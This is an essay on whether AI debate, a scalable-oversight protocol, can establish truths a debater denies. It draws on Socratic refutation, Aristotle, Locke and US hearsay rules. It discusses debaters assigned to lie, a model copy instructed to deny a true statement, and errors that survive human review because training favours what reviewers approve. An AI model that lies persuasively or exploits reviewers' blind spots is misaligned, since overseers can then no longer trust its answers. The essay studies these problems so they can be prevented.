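# Whether debate protocols can establish truths a debater denies

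## The debate game and the question of denial

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their human supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It relies on the old idea that someone who could not have found the truth alone may still recognise it after hearing two opponents attack each other's case. An equally old difficulty is that a debater can deny something true, keep denying it under questioning, and lose the argument without anyone learning the truth.

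### Why people may be unable to check

Debate is one response to scalable oversight, the problem of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. The problem arises because, for much of what an AI system does, developers train it by having people rate or compare its outputs, and it learns to produce what they rate highly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe the task as giving accurate feedback during training although human judges have limited skill and time. If the feedback is systematically wrong, the system learns the error.

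Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. For others, such as a robot's backflip, a person can't demonstrate the task but can recognize when it is done well. In still other tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, even with an explanation. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so on.

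Work of this last sort is already common. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many decisions with more than one plausible option, and some unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the analysis around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the finished project directly.

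Reviewers also miss many errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of 203 peer reviewers. Of ten major errors, they caught only about one in three, and 68% of them overlooked the fact that the conclusions did not follow from the results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect AI research to be even harder to check. Training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems also make mistakes a human colleague would not, such as giving a covert test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Some of their arguments may rest on concepts that people do not have.

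Volume is another problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts at once, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution. That is strong language, and mathematics is the field where machine checking helps most. But their point about attention holds even if every proof is correct, because the number of people able to read and absorb the manuscripts did not grow when they arrived. The pressure is unlikely to ease soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

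Having more AI systems do the reviewing helps less than one would hope, because models trained on similar data share errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports a case in which a panel of nine model judges from seven families was equivalent to about two independent votes. Debate instead gives the second system a reason to look for faults. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the leading protocol in the field but proposes replacing the contest with a kind of mediation. Another rival is amplification, in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers.

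### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game that Irving and colleagues define has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

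The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate is used for training. Afterwards, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, training a system to win also trains it to be honest. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

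Some further rules distinguish the game from ordinary debate. A debater need only expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments and may ignore the rest. A debater who drops its answer mid-debate for a better one loses. This rule makes sense in training, where the designers assume that both sides open with the best case they have. A debater may plead ignorance but must then convince the judge that the plea is justified. Under these rules, a debater's statements become commitments, meaning that it can be held to what it has said or granted, even if the statement is false or the debater doesn't believe it.

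That qualification about belief matters in practice because experimenters usually assign the sides. In the game as Irving and colleagues intend it, the debaters choose what to argue for, and no one has to lie. But in their own tests, Irving and colleagues assign one debater to be honest and the other to lie. They reason that if the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy. They also propose a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They recommend assigning those sides at random, because both players might otherwise tell the truth out of habit, leaving the judge no lie to detect.

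In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters and gave one a true statement to defend and the other a false one. They also required each copy to keep its reasoning consistent with its side, because they feared that two systems trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and merely word it differently. The copy that denied the true statement therefore did so on instruction. When sides are assigned, a judge cannot treat a firm denial as a sign of conviction, and a concession may not be sincere either.

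### What a debater can deny

Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are up to 30. (A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself.) Alice says 10, which is correct, and Bob says 11. When Alice asks Bob about the two halves of the range, he grants that there are 6 primes up to 15 and 3 from 16 to 30. These add up to 9, which contradicts his answer of 11, but both totals are wrong.

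Bob can still refuse to agree, and what Alice should do next depends on what he disputes. Besnard and Hunter, in *Logical Argumentation*, separate an argument into its reasons, its claim, and the method of inference that is supposed to lead from the reasons to the claim. Bob can reject any of these, and he can also dispute what the words mean.

He might deny the conclusion by repeating that there are 11 primes, without naming a fault in Alice's reasoning. He loses nothing by doing this, and it gives the judge nothing to examine, so Alice's best move is to ask which step he rejects.

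Alice's opponent might deny a premise. Suppose he withdraws his count of 3 and says there are 5 primes from 16 to 30. His position is now consistent, since 6 and 5 make 11, but it remains false. Alice has still gained something, because they now disagree about fifteen numbers instead of thirty.

A dispute over meaning looks much the same from outside but needs different treatment. Suppose Bob counts 1 as a prime. By that definition there are 11 primes up to 30, so his answer was correct in his own sense of the word, and Alice could not settle the disagreement by recounting. His definition still doesn't fit what he granted about the halves, whose counts would have to be 7 and 4. Mathematicians now have disputes of this type over machine-checked work. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*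 (Louadi, 2026) reports that four weeks later one of them was still in dispute, over whether its formal version matched what was claimed. Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people have to decide whether those definitions capture the question they had in mind. The ten results used 218 definitions written specially for them.

Finally, Bob might reject the rule of inference. He grants the 6 and the 3, agrees that the two halves cover the whole range without overlapping, and denies that the total has to be their sum. More counting can't settle this disagreement. Alice can argue for addition, but her argument will use some rule of inference, and Bob may reject that one too.

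A debater who accepts every step of an addition but denies the sum is merely being obstinate, but in other kinds of argument such a denial can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes deductive arguments, in which true premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion, from arguments in which they only make it more likely. Someone can accept every premise of a non-deductive argument and reject its conclusion without contradiction. In the social-science example of Li and colleagues, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the correct published papers support it. A debater could agree about every paper and still deny that a majority is enough. Li and colleagues deal with this by assuming that all parties agree on the rule before the debate begins. This makes the protocol easier to design but leaves open what happens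 when the parties don't agree.

The judge can also reject a premise. Irving and colleagues worry about cases where the judge already believes a false statement, and the honest reply depends on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The judge's denial then decides the outcome, rather than a debater's.

### What the argument is for

Whether Alice succeeded when she caught Bob out depends on what she was trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a classification that goes back to Aristotle. Logical arguments start from true premises and aim to prove their conclusion. Dialectical arguments start from plausible or acceptable premises and aim to convince an opponent. Rhetorical arguments start from what an audience already believes and aim to persuade it. In AI debate the audience is the judge, who must end up better informed and not just persuaded, since a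 liar can be persuasive too. So Alice may want to convince Bob, to inform the judge, or to show what is true, and she can do any one of these without the others.

The natural way to persuade Bob is to argue from his own admissions, and it does not matter much whether they are true. The eighteenth-century English logician Isaac Watts called an argument built on the other party's professed opinions, "whether the opinions be true or false", an *argumentum ad hominem*. (The phrase did not yet mean a personal insult.) Bob now has a reason to give something up, but no indication of what. He may switch to 9, or to 6 and 5, and be as wrong as before. If an experimenter assigned him his side, he may have no opinion to change.

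To show how many primes there are, Alice needs premises that are true regardless of what Bob grants. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument from Bob's 6 and 3 to 9 is valid but not sound, because there are 4 primes from 16 to 30, not 3. Watts had a separate name, *argumentum ad judicium*, for an argument drawn from the nature of things and addressed to everyone's reason.

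The judge learns from the contradiction that 11, 6 and 3 cannot all be correct, and perhaps that Bob is careless with numbers, but not which figure is wrong. 11 could be the true total and 3 a mistake. A judge who rules for Alice on this basis gets the right result partly by luck. If Alice had answered 9, she could have asked Bob the same questions, exposed the same contradiction, and won with a false answer.

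The judge needs a count of the upper half that does not rely on Bob's word. Every number up to 30 that is greater than 1 and not prime is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so the judge can strike out the multiples of those three from 16 to 30, which leaves 17, 19, 23 and 29. With the 6 primes in the lower half, which the judge can check in the same way, that makes 10, and Bob's denial no longer matters. But a judge who can do this does not need debaters. Debate is meant for questions on which the judge cannot do the count, such as the number of primes in a range too long for anyone to list. For such a question, Irving and colleagues would have the debaters keep halving the disputed range until a single number remains to test. Socrates, as Plato portrays him, faced a similar problem, since he too argued from what his opponents granted. In both settings, someone has caught a speaker in a contradiction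 and wants to say which of the speaker's statements is false and what is true in its place. The contradiction does not show this, and the judge cannot work it out alone, so the answer has to come from something else in the debate, which the judge needs a reason to trust that does not depend on either debater's word.

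## What refuting someone from their own commitments shows

A refutation (Greek *elenchos*, usually Latinised as *elenchus*) derives the negation of a speaker's thesis from the speaker's own commitments. In the simplest case, a speaker asserts a thesis T and grants two premises, Q and R. A questioner then shows that if Q and R are both true, T must be false. So at least one of T, Q and R is false.

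Logic alone shows only that T, Q and R are not all true. This rules out one of the eight possible combinations of true and false, and T is true in three of the remaining seven. The questioner used Q and R as premises to conclude that T is false, but one could equally well use T and R to conclude that Q is false, or T and Q to conclude that R is false. Each extra premise adds another statement that could be the false one.

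People who take a refutation to disprove T are usually relying on a judgement, which may be a good one, that Q and R are more credible than T. Suppose a listener who has not yet noticed the conflict gives T an even chance, thinks Q and R are each 95% likely, and treats the three as independent. After learning that they cannot all be true, the listener should raise the probability that T is false from 50% to about 91%. If Q and R also had only even chances, it would rise to just 57%. The refutation is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the listener's prior confidence in Q and R.

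### Courage as endurance

Plato's dialogue *Laches* contains a short refutation. Socrates asks Laches, an Athenian general, what courage is. In the Perseus digital library's translation, Laches first answers that a courageous man stays at his post, faces the enemy and does not run away. Socrates points out that Scythian horsemen fight while retreating, and that the Spartans at Plataea fell back before they turned and won. He also wants an answer that covers courage at sea, in illness, in poverty and in politics. Laches then proposes that courage is a certain endurance of the soul.

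Socrates starts by getting him to narrow this:

1. Courage is one of the noblest qualities.
2. Endurance joined with folly is harmful.
3. Nothing harmful is noble.
4. So foolish endurance is not noble, and therefore is not courage.

Laches accepts that courage, on his account, must be wise endurance. Socrates asks what the wisdom is about. A man who keeps spending money because he knows he will profit is not courageous, and neither is a doctor who steadily refuses a drink to a patient with inflamed lungs. Laches agrees about both, and then grants some comparisons that cause him trouble:

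5. One soldier holds out knowing that help is coming, that the enemy is weaker and that he has the better ground. A soldier on the other side who stands up to him is more courageous.
6. A man who endures in a cavalry fight without knowing how to ride well is more courageous than a skilled horseman. The same is true of slingers, archers and people who dive into wells.
7. People who take such risks without the skill are more foolish than those who have it.
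8. So foolish endurance can be courage.

Line 8 contradicts line 4. Socrates asks whether their statement is correct, and Laches says it is not.

Laches could have kept his definition by giving up something else. He could have denied line 6 and said that the trained diver is at least as brave as the untrained one. When Laches asks what else one can say, Socrates practically invites this denial by replying, "Nothing, provided one thinks so." Laches could also have denied line 2, since some foolhardy acts do a lot of good, or line 1, and allowed that courage is sometimes a bad thing. None of these replies is absurd. Socrates himself leaves the matter open when, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2* (1924), he urges Laches to endure in the search because they might find after all that endurance is courage. Laches still feels that he knows what courage is and is annoyed that he cannot say it.

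### Vlastos's problem

Elsewhere Socrates talks as if he had shown more. In the *Gorgias* he asks whether he has not proved that what he said is true. In the *Protagoras* he finds that the claim that each thing has only one contrary conflicts with the claim that wisdom is distinct from temperance, and he asks which to give up. Potter (1993) points out in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* that Socrates then rejects the second claim, which was Protagoras's own thesis, although the argument has not shown which of the two is false.

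In "The Socratic Elenchus" (1983), Gregory Vlastos, a historian of Greek philosophy, describes Socrates's method of refutation. The other person asserts a thesis he believes. Socrates gets him to agree to some premises, deduces the negation of the thesis from them without arguing for the premises themselves, and then claims to have proved the thesis false. Vlastos asks what entitles Socrates to that claim when the premises are "logically unsecured within the argument". According to Wolfsdorf (2012), in *Socratic Philosophizing*, most scholarship on the method in the quarter of a century after the paper tried to solve this problem, dissolve it or criticise other people's solutions.

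His solution credits Socrates with two assumptions, A and B, from which a third statement follows:

- A: Anyone who holds a false moral belief also holds, at the same time, true beliefs that entail its negation.
- B: Socrates's own moral beliefs are consistent.
- C: All of Socrates's moral beliefs are true.

C follows from A and B. If Socrates held a false moral belief, then by A he would also hold true beliefs that entail its negation, so his beliefs would be inconsistent, which B rules out. If C is true, the premises Socrates accepts are true, and a thesis that conflicts with them is false. A also means that an opponent can't save his thesis by rejecting a premise. If Laches had denied that courage is noble, he would still have had other beliefs from which Socrates could argue against his definition. On Vlastos's account, Socrates never argues for A. He trusts it, as he trusts B, because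 it has held up in every discussion he has had.

A is a very strong claim about human beings, and it can fail in a simple way. Potter imagines someone who has one false belief and only one true belief that contradicts it. He sees the conflict, does not know which belief is wrong, and discards the true one, so his beliefs become consistent but he is still wrong. (Bob did much the same with the prime numbers when he replaced his 3 with a 5.) A can hold only if no one can give up the true beliefs that would correct their errors. Potter considers whether people could protect those beliefs by keeping whatever others also accept, but everyone may accept the same false premise. He also finds a circularity in B. Socrates could discover that his beliefs were consistent only by using the elenchus, so B cannot have been his reason for starting to use it.

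### Kraut, Brickhouse and Smith, and Benson

Richard Kraut replied to Vlastos in the same volume that there was no problem to solve. According to Wolfsdorf, Kraut argued that every argument has premises it doesn't argue for, so if that disqualified a proof, there would be no proofs. Socrates thinks his premises are true, often because they look obvious, such as the premise that doing well and doing badly are opposites. He can rely on them until someone gives him a reason to doubt them. Kraut also thought it would be arrogant of Socrates to believe A, because Socrates has a finite stock of arguments and can't be sure of finding a new one whenever an opponent withdraws a premise. And if Socrates' frequent professions of perplexity are sincere, as Kraut thinks they are, B is false as well.

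Vlastos conceded that only the *Gorgias* gives evidence that Socrates held A. He now said that in the earlier dialogues Socrates picks premises so reasonable, and so entrenched in the other person's thinking, that he sees no serious risk of anyone abandoning them to save a thesis, and in fact no one does.

Kraut is right that a proof may rest on premises it doesn't defend, but it establishes its conclusion only if those premises are true. That Socrates's opponents stand by their premises is little evidence of this, since Plato wrote what they say. An opponent who cares only about winning has good reason to withdraw a premise once he sees that it will be used to refute him.

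Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith criticized the reasoning from A and B to C. They argued first that Socrates's experience could not support A. Each refutation reveals a conflict but doesn't show which of the conflicting beliefs is true, so a long run of refutations doesn't show it either. They also argued that C doesn't follow from A and B. According to A, a person with a false moral belief will have true beliefs that contradict it, but these need not be moral beliefs. Socrates's moral beliefs could therefore be consistent with one another, as B requires, and include a false one that conflicts only with something he believes about non-moral facts. A few beliefs can easily be consistent even when one is false, as in Brickhouse and Smith's example of the pair "Socrates is married to Xanthippe" and "Socrates can fly".

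Vlastos could close the gap by extending B to every belief Socrates uses as a premise, moral or not. Brickhouse and Smith see no evidence that Socrates had tested his non-moral beliefs that thoroughly. Ronald Polansky was less sure, because Socrates's non-moral premises seem to have stayed consistent with his moral ones throughout his many arguments. But Polansky also objected that if Socrates already believes all the premises, and they entail that the thesis is false, it is hard to see what he learns by refuting it. The elenchus then seems to be a way of passing on conclusions he reached by other means.

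In Brickhouse and Smith's 1991 account, a single refutation matters less than a long series. A person who discovers a conflict among his moral beliefs tends to drop the ones he holds less firmly. Socrates has questioned many people who disagreed with him, and they have always yielded to his view, while his own beliefs have survived the same treatment. He can take this as inductive evidence that his beliefs are right, but its value depends on the sample. Socrates chose the questions, and a false belief can survive because nobody has found a good argument against it. Brickhouse and Smith also recognize that refutation would make someone a worse person if his firmer beliefs were the wrong ones. They reply that, in Socrates's experience, people's deepest moral beliefs turn out to be right, which is close to what Vlastos had to assume.

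Hugh Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, denies that Socrates is trying to show the thesis false. Benson argues that, to use a premise, Socrates requires only that the other person believe it and recognise that he does. The other person must believe the thesis too. Socrates therefore has no grounds for ranking the premises above the thesis, and can conclude only that the premises and the thesis are not all true. Benson's evidence includes the exchange about the divers, where Socrates accepts the premise on the sole condition that Laches believes it.

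On this reading, the refutation shows that Laches lacks the knowledge he claimed, because a person who knew what courage is would have consistent beliefs about it and Laches does not. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation* draws the same conclusion. Even this modest conclusion needs the extra premise that knowledge requires consistency, but that premise is much easier to accept than any of the premises about courage. The person refuted may still not be persuaded. By Benson's count, Socrates examines the supposed wisdom of 21 people in these dialogues, confirms it in no case, and convinces only seven of them that they are ignorant.

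Kraut and Benson disagree about what Socrates was doing, but their logical points are compatible. A refutation can be a proof if there is good reason to think its premises true, and an opponent's agreement is not in itself such a reason. Socrates sometimes supplies part of that reason within the argument. Adams, another scholar in Wolfsdorf's survey, notes that when Socrates refutes the claim that temperance is calmness, he gives many examples in which calmness is no finer than vigour. A listener can consider those examples regardless of what the person being questioned thinks of them.

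### Davidson and the truth in everyone

In *Plato's Philosopher* (1985), the philosopher Donald Davidson took Vlastos's question beyond the study of Plato, asking whether philosophy can do more than remove contradictions from what people already believe. Everyone almost certainly has some false beliefs and doesn't know which ones they are. Making our beliefs consistent, he wrote, "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge". He nevertheless thought that Plato, after trying and discarding other methods, returned late in life to something like the elenchus as a way to reach truth through consistency. Davidson thinks this return depends on the assumption, quoted in Gjesdal's *Davidson and Gadamer on Plato's Dialectical Ethics* (2014), that there is "enough truth in everyone" to give hope of learning what a good life is.

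Davidson had his own reasons to like that assumption. In his theory of interpretation, we can work out what someone means and believes only by supposing that they are mostly right about the world we share. If so, no one we can understand is wrong about nearly everything. This gives Vlastos's A only limited support, because a person could be right about most things and still hold a false moral belief that their other beliefs don't contradict.

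Davidson also finds it odd that Socrates angrily refuses when Protagoras offers to grant a point just to keep the argument moving, and that he tells others to say what they really think. Logic does not require this, because statements can be inconsistent whether or not anyone believes them. Sincerity matters if the beliefs are supposed to be evidence of something. For Benson, they show whether the speaker has knowledge, and for Vlastos and Davidson, they include truths that questioning can draw on. A debater arguing an assigned side gives the questioner neither evidence of its knowledge nor true beliefs to draw on. The copy of Claude that Carro and colleagues told to deny a true statement could contradict itself, but its commitments were not the beliefs that A is about.

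### Aristotle's art of examination

Aristotle gave the first exact definition of refutation, in *On Sophistical Refutations*. The questioner must deduce the contradictory of what the answerer said, from points the answerer has granted, without including the original point at issue among them. The contradiction must concern the thing itself and not merely the word for it, and must hold in the same respect, relation, manner and time. An argument that breaks any of these conditions only looks like a refutation. (The whole procedure assumes that the answerer objects to contradicting himself, which Aristotle had to defend separately against people who claimed not to.)

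The argument with Laches may fail this test. In line 2, folly seems to be bad judgement about what is worth enduring, while in line 7 it is lack of skill. A man who cannot dive but goes down a well to save a child is foolish in the second sense and perhaps not in the first. If the word has changed meaning, lines 4 and 8 do not conflict, and Laches could keep wise endurance as his definition by explaining which kind of wisdom he meant. He does not notice the change, so an onlooker can learn little from his surrender about whether the refutation was real.

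Aristotle also requires more of a proof than of a dialectical argument. A demonstration, the kind of argument that yields scientific knowledge, starts from the principles of its subject. In the *Posterior Analytics* he requires its premises to be true, better known than the conclusion, and the explanation of it. Someone giving a demonstration lays down the premises, while a dialectical questioner has to ask for them and works from reputable opinions, meaning those accepted by everyone, by most people, or by the wise. A dialectical argument can be valid without being a demonstration, because reputable opinions are sometimes false and may not explain the conclusion even when they are true.

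Aristotle's art of examination, or *peirastic*, is a branch of dialectic for testing people who claim to know something. The examiner argues from premises that the answerer accepts and that anyone with that knowledge must know. Aristotle holds that the examiner need not know the subject, because every field has consequences that people can know without mastering it but that anyone who has mastered it must know. A wrong answer about one of these consequences therefore shows that the answerer lacks mastery, though a right answer doesn't show that they have it.

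Alice can examine Bob in this way without counting any primes herself. Anyone who has counted the primes up to 30 knows that the counts for the two halves must add up to the total. Bob says there are 11 in total, with 6 in one half and 3 in the other, so he does not know what he claims to know.

She has not found out how many primes there are. Bob would have failed the same questions if he had said 10, 6 and 3, and passed if he had said 11, 6 and 5. A speaker can therefore fail the examination with a true thesis or pass it with a false one. The examination tests expertise, and it bears on the thesis only to the extent that the judge was accepting it on the speaker's authority. A judge who believed 11 because Bob seemed to know about numbers has lost that reason, but has gained no reason to believe anything else.

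Socrates used refutation in front of judges at his own trial. Under questioning, his accuser Meletus says that Socrates believes in no gods at all, though the indictment charges him with introducing new divine beings. The Routledge encyclopedia cites this exchange as an example of the elenchus, but Benson thinks it is not a genuine one, because Socrates wants the jurors, rather than Meletus himself, to see that Meletus is ignorant. That makes it more like AI debate, where a debater also questions an opponent for the benefit of a third party. The jurors had good reason to conclude that Meletus had not thought his accusation through. But the contradiction had no bearing on whether Socrates had corrupted the young, which was also part of the charge, and they convicted him.

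### Locke on arguing from concessions

John Locke stated the limits of this kind of argument in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He lists four ways people try to win others' assent, or at least to silence them. They appeal to an authority whom it would seem insolent to contradict, demand that an opponent accept their proof or produce a better one, press an opponent with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions (*ad hominem*), or offer proofs drawn from the foundations of knowledge or probability (*ad judicium*). Watts later described the last two under the same names.

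Locke says that only the fourth brings any real instruction. He excludes the third because another man can prove me wrong and still be wrong himself. Locke allows that discovering my error may dispose me to receive the truth, but he says the truth itself has to come from proofs and from "light arising from the nature of things themselves".

Anyone who follows the deduction can be certain that Bob's commitments conflict. But Locke's complaint is that such a refutation gives no knowledge of the subject under discussion, and he is right, because Alice could have refuted Bob just as well if her own answer had been wrong.

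A single argument can still belong to both of Locke's last two kinds. Suppose Bob grants that there are 6 primes up to 15 and 4 from 16 to 30, and the judge has separately checked both counts. When Alice adds the counts, she presses Bob with his own concessions and also proves to the judge that the total is 10. If the judge had checked nothing, the same words would be only an argument *ad hominem* for that judge.

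### Witnesses who contradict themselves

American federal courts long had a rule that separated discrediting a speaker from proving a fact, but they have recently given up most of it. Suppose a witness testifies that a traffic light was green, but months earlier he told a police officer it was red. The opposing lawyer may bring up the earlier statement to impeach the witness, or give the jurors a reason to doubt him. Whether the jurors may also treat the statement as evidence that the light was red is a separate question.

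Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception or exemption applies. A lawyer who offers the remark about the red light only to show that the witness tells different stories is not trying to prove that the light was red, so the hearsay rule does not exclude the remark. Under the old rule, most earlier inconsistent statements could be admitted only for that purpose. As the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) explains, a judge had to tell the jurors, on request, that they could use the statement to assess the witness's credibility but not as proof of a fact. If there was no other evidence about the light, jurors who disbelieved the witness's testimony that it was green would still have no evidence that it was red.

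The main exception covered statements made under penalty of perjury at a trial, hearing, deposition or other proceeding. The committee notes that this mostly helped prosecutors, whose witnesses sometimes told a grand jury one thing and the trial jury another. The rules also let jurors treat as evidence a witness's earlier identification of a person and some earlier statements that agree with his testimony. If the speaker is a party to the case, the other side can generally use his past statements as evidence against him.

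In April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment that removes the oath requirement from 1 December 2026. Under the amendment, a witness's earlier inconsistent statement is not hearsay if the witness testifies and is open to cross-examination about it. Jurors may therefore use the statement both to doubt the witness and as evidence of what it asserts. Judges can still exclude it under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. Since 2024, a lawyer must also normally give the witness a chance to explain or deny the statement before introducing outside evidence of it (American Association for Justice, *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*).

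One of the committee's reasons for the change was that the old instruction confused people. Even a law firm that opposed the amendment for fear of faked recordings accepted that most jurors could not keep the two uses apart. The committee also argued that the usual dangers of hearsay hardly arise when the speaker is in court, since the jurors can watch him explain the inconsistency or deny it. The old rule had rested partly on a worry that a witness who denies making the statement is hard to cross-examine, but the committee replied that there is "effective cross-examination in the very denial".

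The amendment does not change the logic of contradiction. "Red" and "green" cannot both be true, and both are false if the light was amber. The earlier statement is evidence of red because the witness was at the crossroads and less time had passed since he saw the light when he spoke to the officer. A man who had never been near the place could contradict himself in the same way, and neither of his statements would be evidence about the light. Similarly, Bob's commitment to 3 is evidence of how many primes there are from 16 to 30 only if he has some way of knowing the number.

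Colin Miller, a law professor who opposed the amendment, objected that a jury could convict a defendant solely on a statement that the witness does not stand by. According to the committee's note, the rule "governs admissibility, not sufficiency". Jurors may now weigh the earlier statement as evidence, but the amendment does not make that statement enough to prove the case.

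## Opponents who deny logic itself

Laches gave up his definition of courage because he did not want to contradict himself. Someone who did not mind contradicting himself could have kept both the definition and the admissions that contradicted it. To refute him, Socrates would first have had to show that contradictions cannot be true, and it is hard to see how anyone could argue for that without assuming it.

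In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argues against an opponent who rejects the principle of non-contradiction. Under this principle, the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. A table can be red today and green tomorrow, or red on top and green underneath, but its top cannot be both red and not red at the same time. Some people thought that Heraclitus had denied this principle.

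### Why Aristotle offers no demonstration

Aristotle says that asking for a demonstration of the principle of non-contradiction shows a lack of education. A demonstration would need premises better known than the principle, and he thinks there are none, because the principle is the starting point for all the other axioms. He also argues that not everything can be demonstrated. If every premise needed a demonstration, the chain would never end and nothing would be demonstrated. Some things must therefore be accepted without demonstration, and he challenges his opponents to name a better candidate than this principle.

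In *Aristotle's argument from truth in Metaphysics Γ 4*, Clay finds a third reason for Aristotle's remark that a demonstration of the principle of non-contradiction might seem to beg the question. On Aristotle's account, a true premise states that something is so as opposed to not being so. Because the principle is about everything, at least one premise in its demonstration would have to be about everything too. That premise could be true, in Aristotle's sense, only if nothing were both so and not so, which is what the demonstration was supposed to show.

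Aristotle goes further and holds that no one can believe the principle of non-contradiction is false, though people may say it is without believing it. He argues that believing something and believing its opposite are contrary states, and that one person cannot be in contrary states at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* calls this a bad argument, because it confuses believing that something is not so with not believing that it is so. The argument also applies the disputed principle to the believer. People plainly do hold contradictory beliefs, as Socrates often found. The philosopher Jonathan Lear replies that Aristotle meant only contradictions that the believer recognises.

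### The proof by refutation

In place of a demonstration Aristotle offers a refutation, for which the opponent has to supply the starting point. Aristotle does not ask him to state that anything is or is not the case, since he could object that this already assumes the principle. He need only say something that means something, both to himself and to someone else. Aristotle's example is the word "man", with "two-footed animal" as a stand-in for its definition. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

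1. The opponent says "man" and means something by it.
2. The word has one meaning, or a limited number of them, in which case each can have a word of its own. A word with unlimited meanings would mean nothing.
3. "Being a man" does not mean the same as "not being a man". If it did, calling something a man would be no different from denying that it was one.
4. If "man" means two-footed animal, then anything that is a man must be a two-footed animal.
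5. What must be so cannot fail to be so. A man therefore cannot, at the same time, not be a two-footed animal.
6. So it cannot be true to say of the same thing, at the same time, that it is a man and that it is not a man.

Aristotle rejects two replies the opponent might make. The first is that other people could use "not-man" for what he calls a man. Aristotle answers that this is a difference in names, while the dispute is about facts. The second is to answer the question "Is this a man?" by saying that it is a man and also white, and so also something other than a man. Aristotle answers that being white doesn't stop the thing from being a man, and that since it has endlessly many such attributes, the opponent should list all of them or none.

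Socrates tried to show that the other person's commitments conflicted. Aristotle's opponent would readily admit that, so Aristotle has to show that the opponent is committed to at least one thing without also being committed to its denial. How much this achieves depends on how much the opponent denies. If he says that everything is both so and not so, a single exception refutes him. Aristotle mostly has this opponent in mind, and argues that on his view the same thing would be a man, a wall and a trireme (a warship).

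Dialetheists, who say that only a few contradictions are true, can concede the point about men without giving up their view. They often cite the liar paradox. A man's statement "I am lying" seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false, and the dialetheist concludes that it is both. *How to Defend the Law of Non-Contradiction without Incurring the Dialetheist's Charge* (Simionato, 2024) describes how the Italian philosopher Emanuele Severino tried to extend Aristotle's proof to this opponent. The dialetheist must definitely separate the statements that are both true and false from the rest, or he has not said which contradictions he accepts. This shows that his theory needs some consistency, but not that the statements he has set apart are consistent, and Severino saw that he needed a further argument for that.

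### The opponent who says nothing

The proof cannot start if the opponent refuses to speak. Aristotle says such a man is no better than a vegetable, and it would be absurd to argue with him. He tells of Cratylus, a follower of Heraclitus, who came to think it wrong to say anything and only moved his finger. An opponent who stays silent cannot be refuted, but he has not denied anything either.

Someone who denies logic still has to act. Aristotle asks why such a man walks to Megara when he thinks he ought to, instead of staying at home, and why he doesn't walk into a well or over a precipice. Evidently he does not think that falling in is equally good and not good. The Persian philosopher Avicenna, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommended subjecting the obstinate denier to fire, since he holds that fire and not-fire are identical, and then beating and starving him on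 the same grounds.

Beating a man who denies the law of non-contradiction, as Avicenna proposed, would add nothing to Aristotle's evidence that the man walks around a well rather than into it. Begging for the beating to stop shows that he prefers one thing to another, which avoiding the well already showed, and people under torture will agree to anything. The well is better evidence, but it supports only a limited conclusion. Aristotle claims only that everyone firmly judges some things to be better than others, and he allows that people may not be so definite about everything. Avoiding wells doesn't show that someone rejects every contradiction, since a dialetheist who thinks that the liar's statement is both true and false will avoid them too.

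The denier might also say he merely acts as if he believed the well was dangerous. He must then explain how this differs from believing it. If he says he just follows how things look to him, the well must look dangerous without looking equally safe, or he would have no reason to step aside.

### What the proof assumes

Lear (1980), in *Proof by refutation*, raises the objection that the proof fails if its purpose is to make an opponent stop denying the conclusion. A man who accepts contradictions can agree that everything he says is false and add that it is also true. He can accept all six steps of the proof, including the conclusion, and still deny the conclusion.

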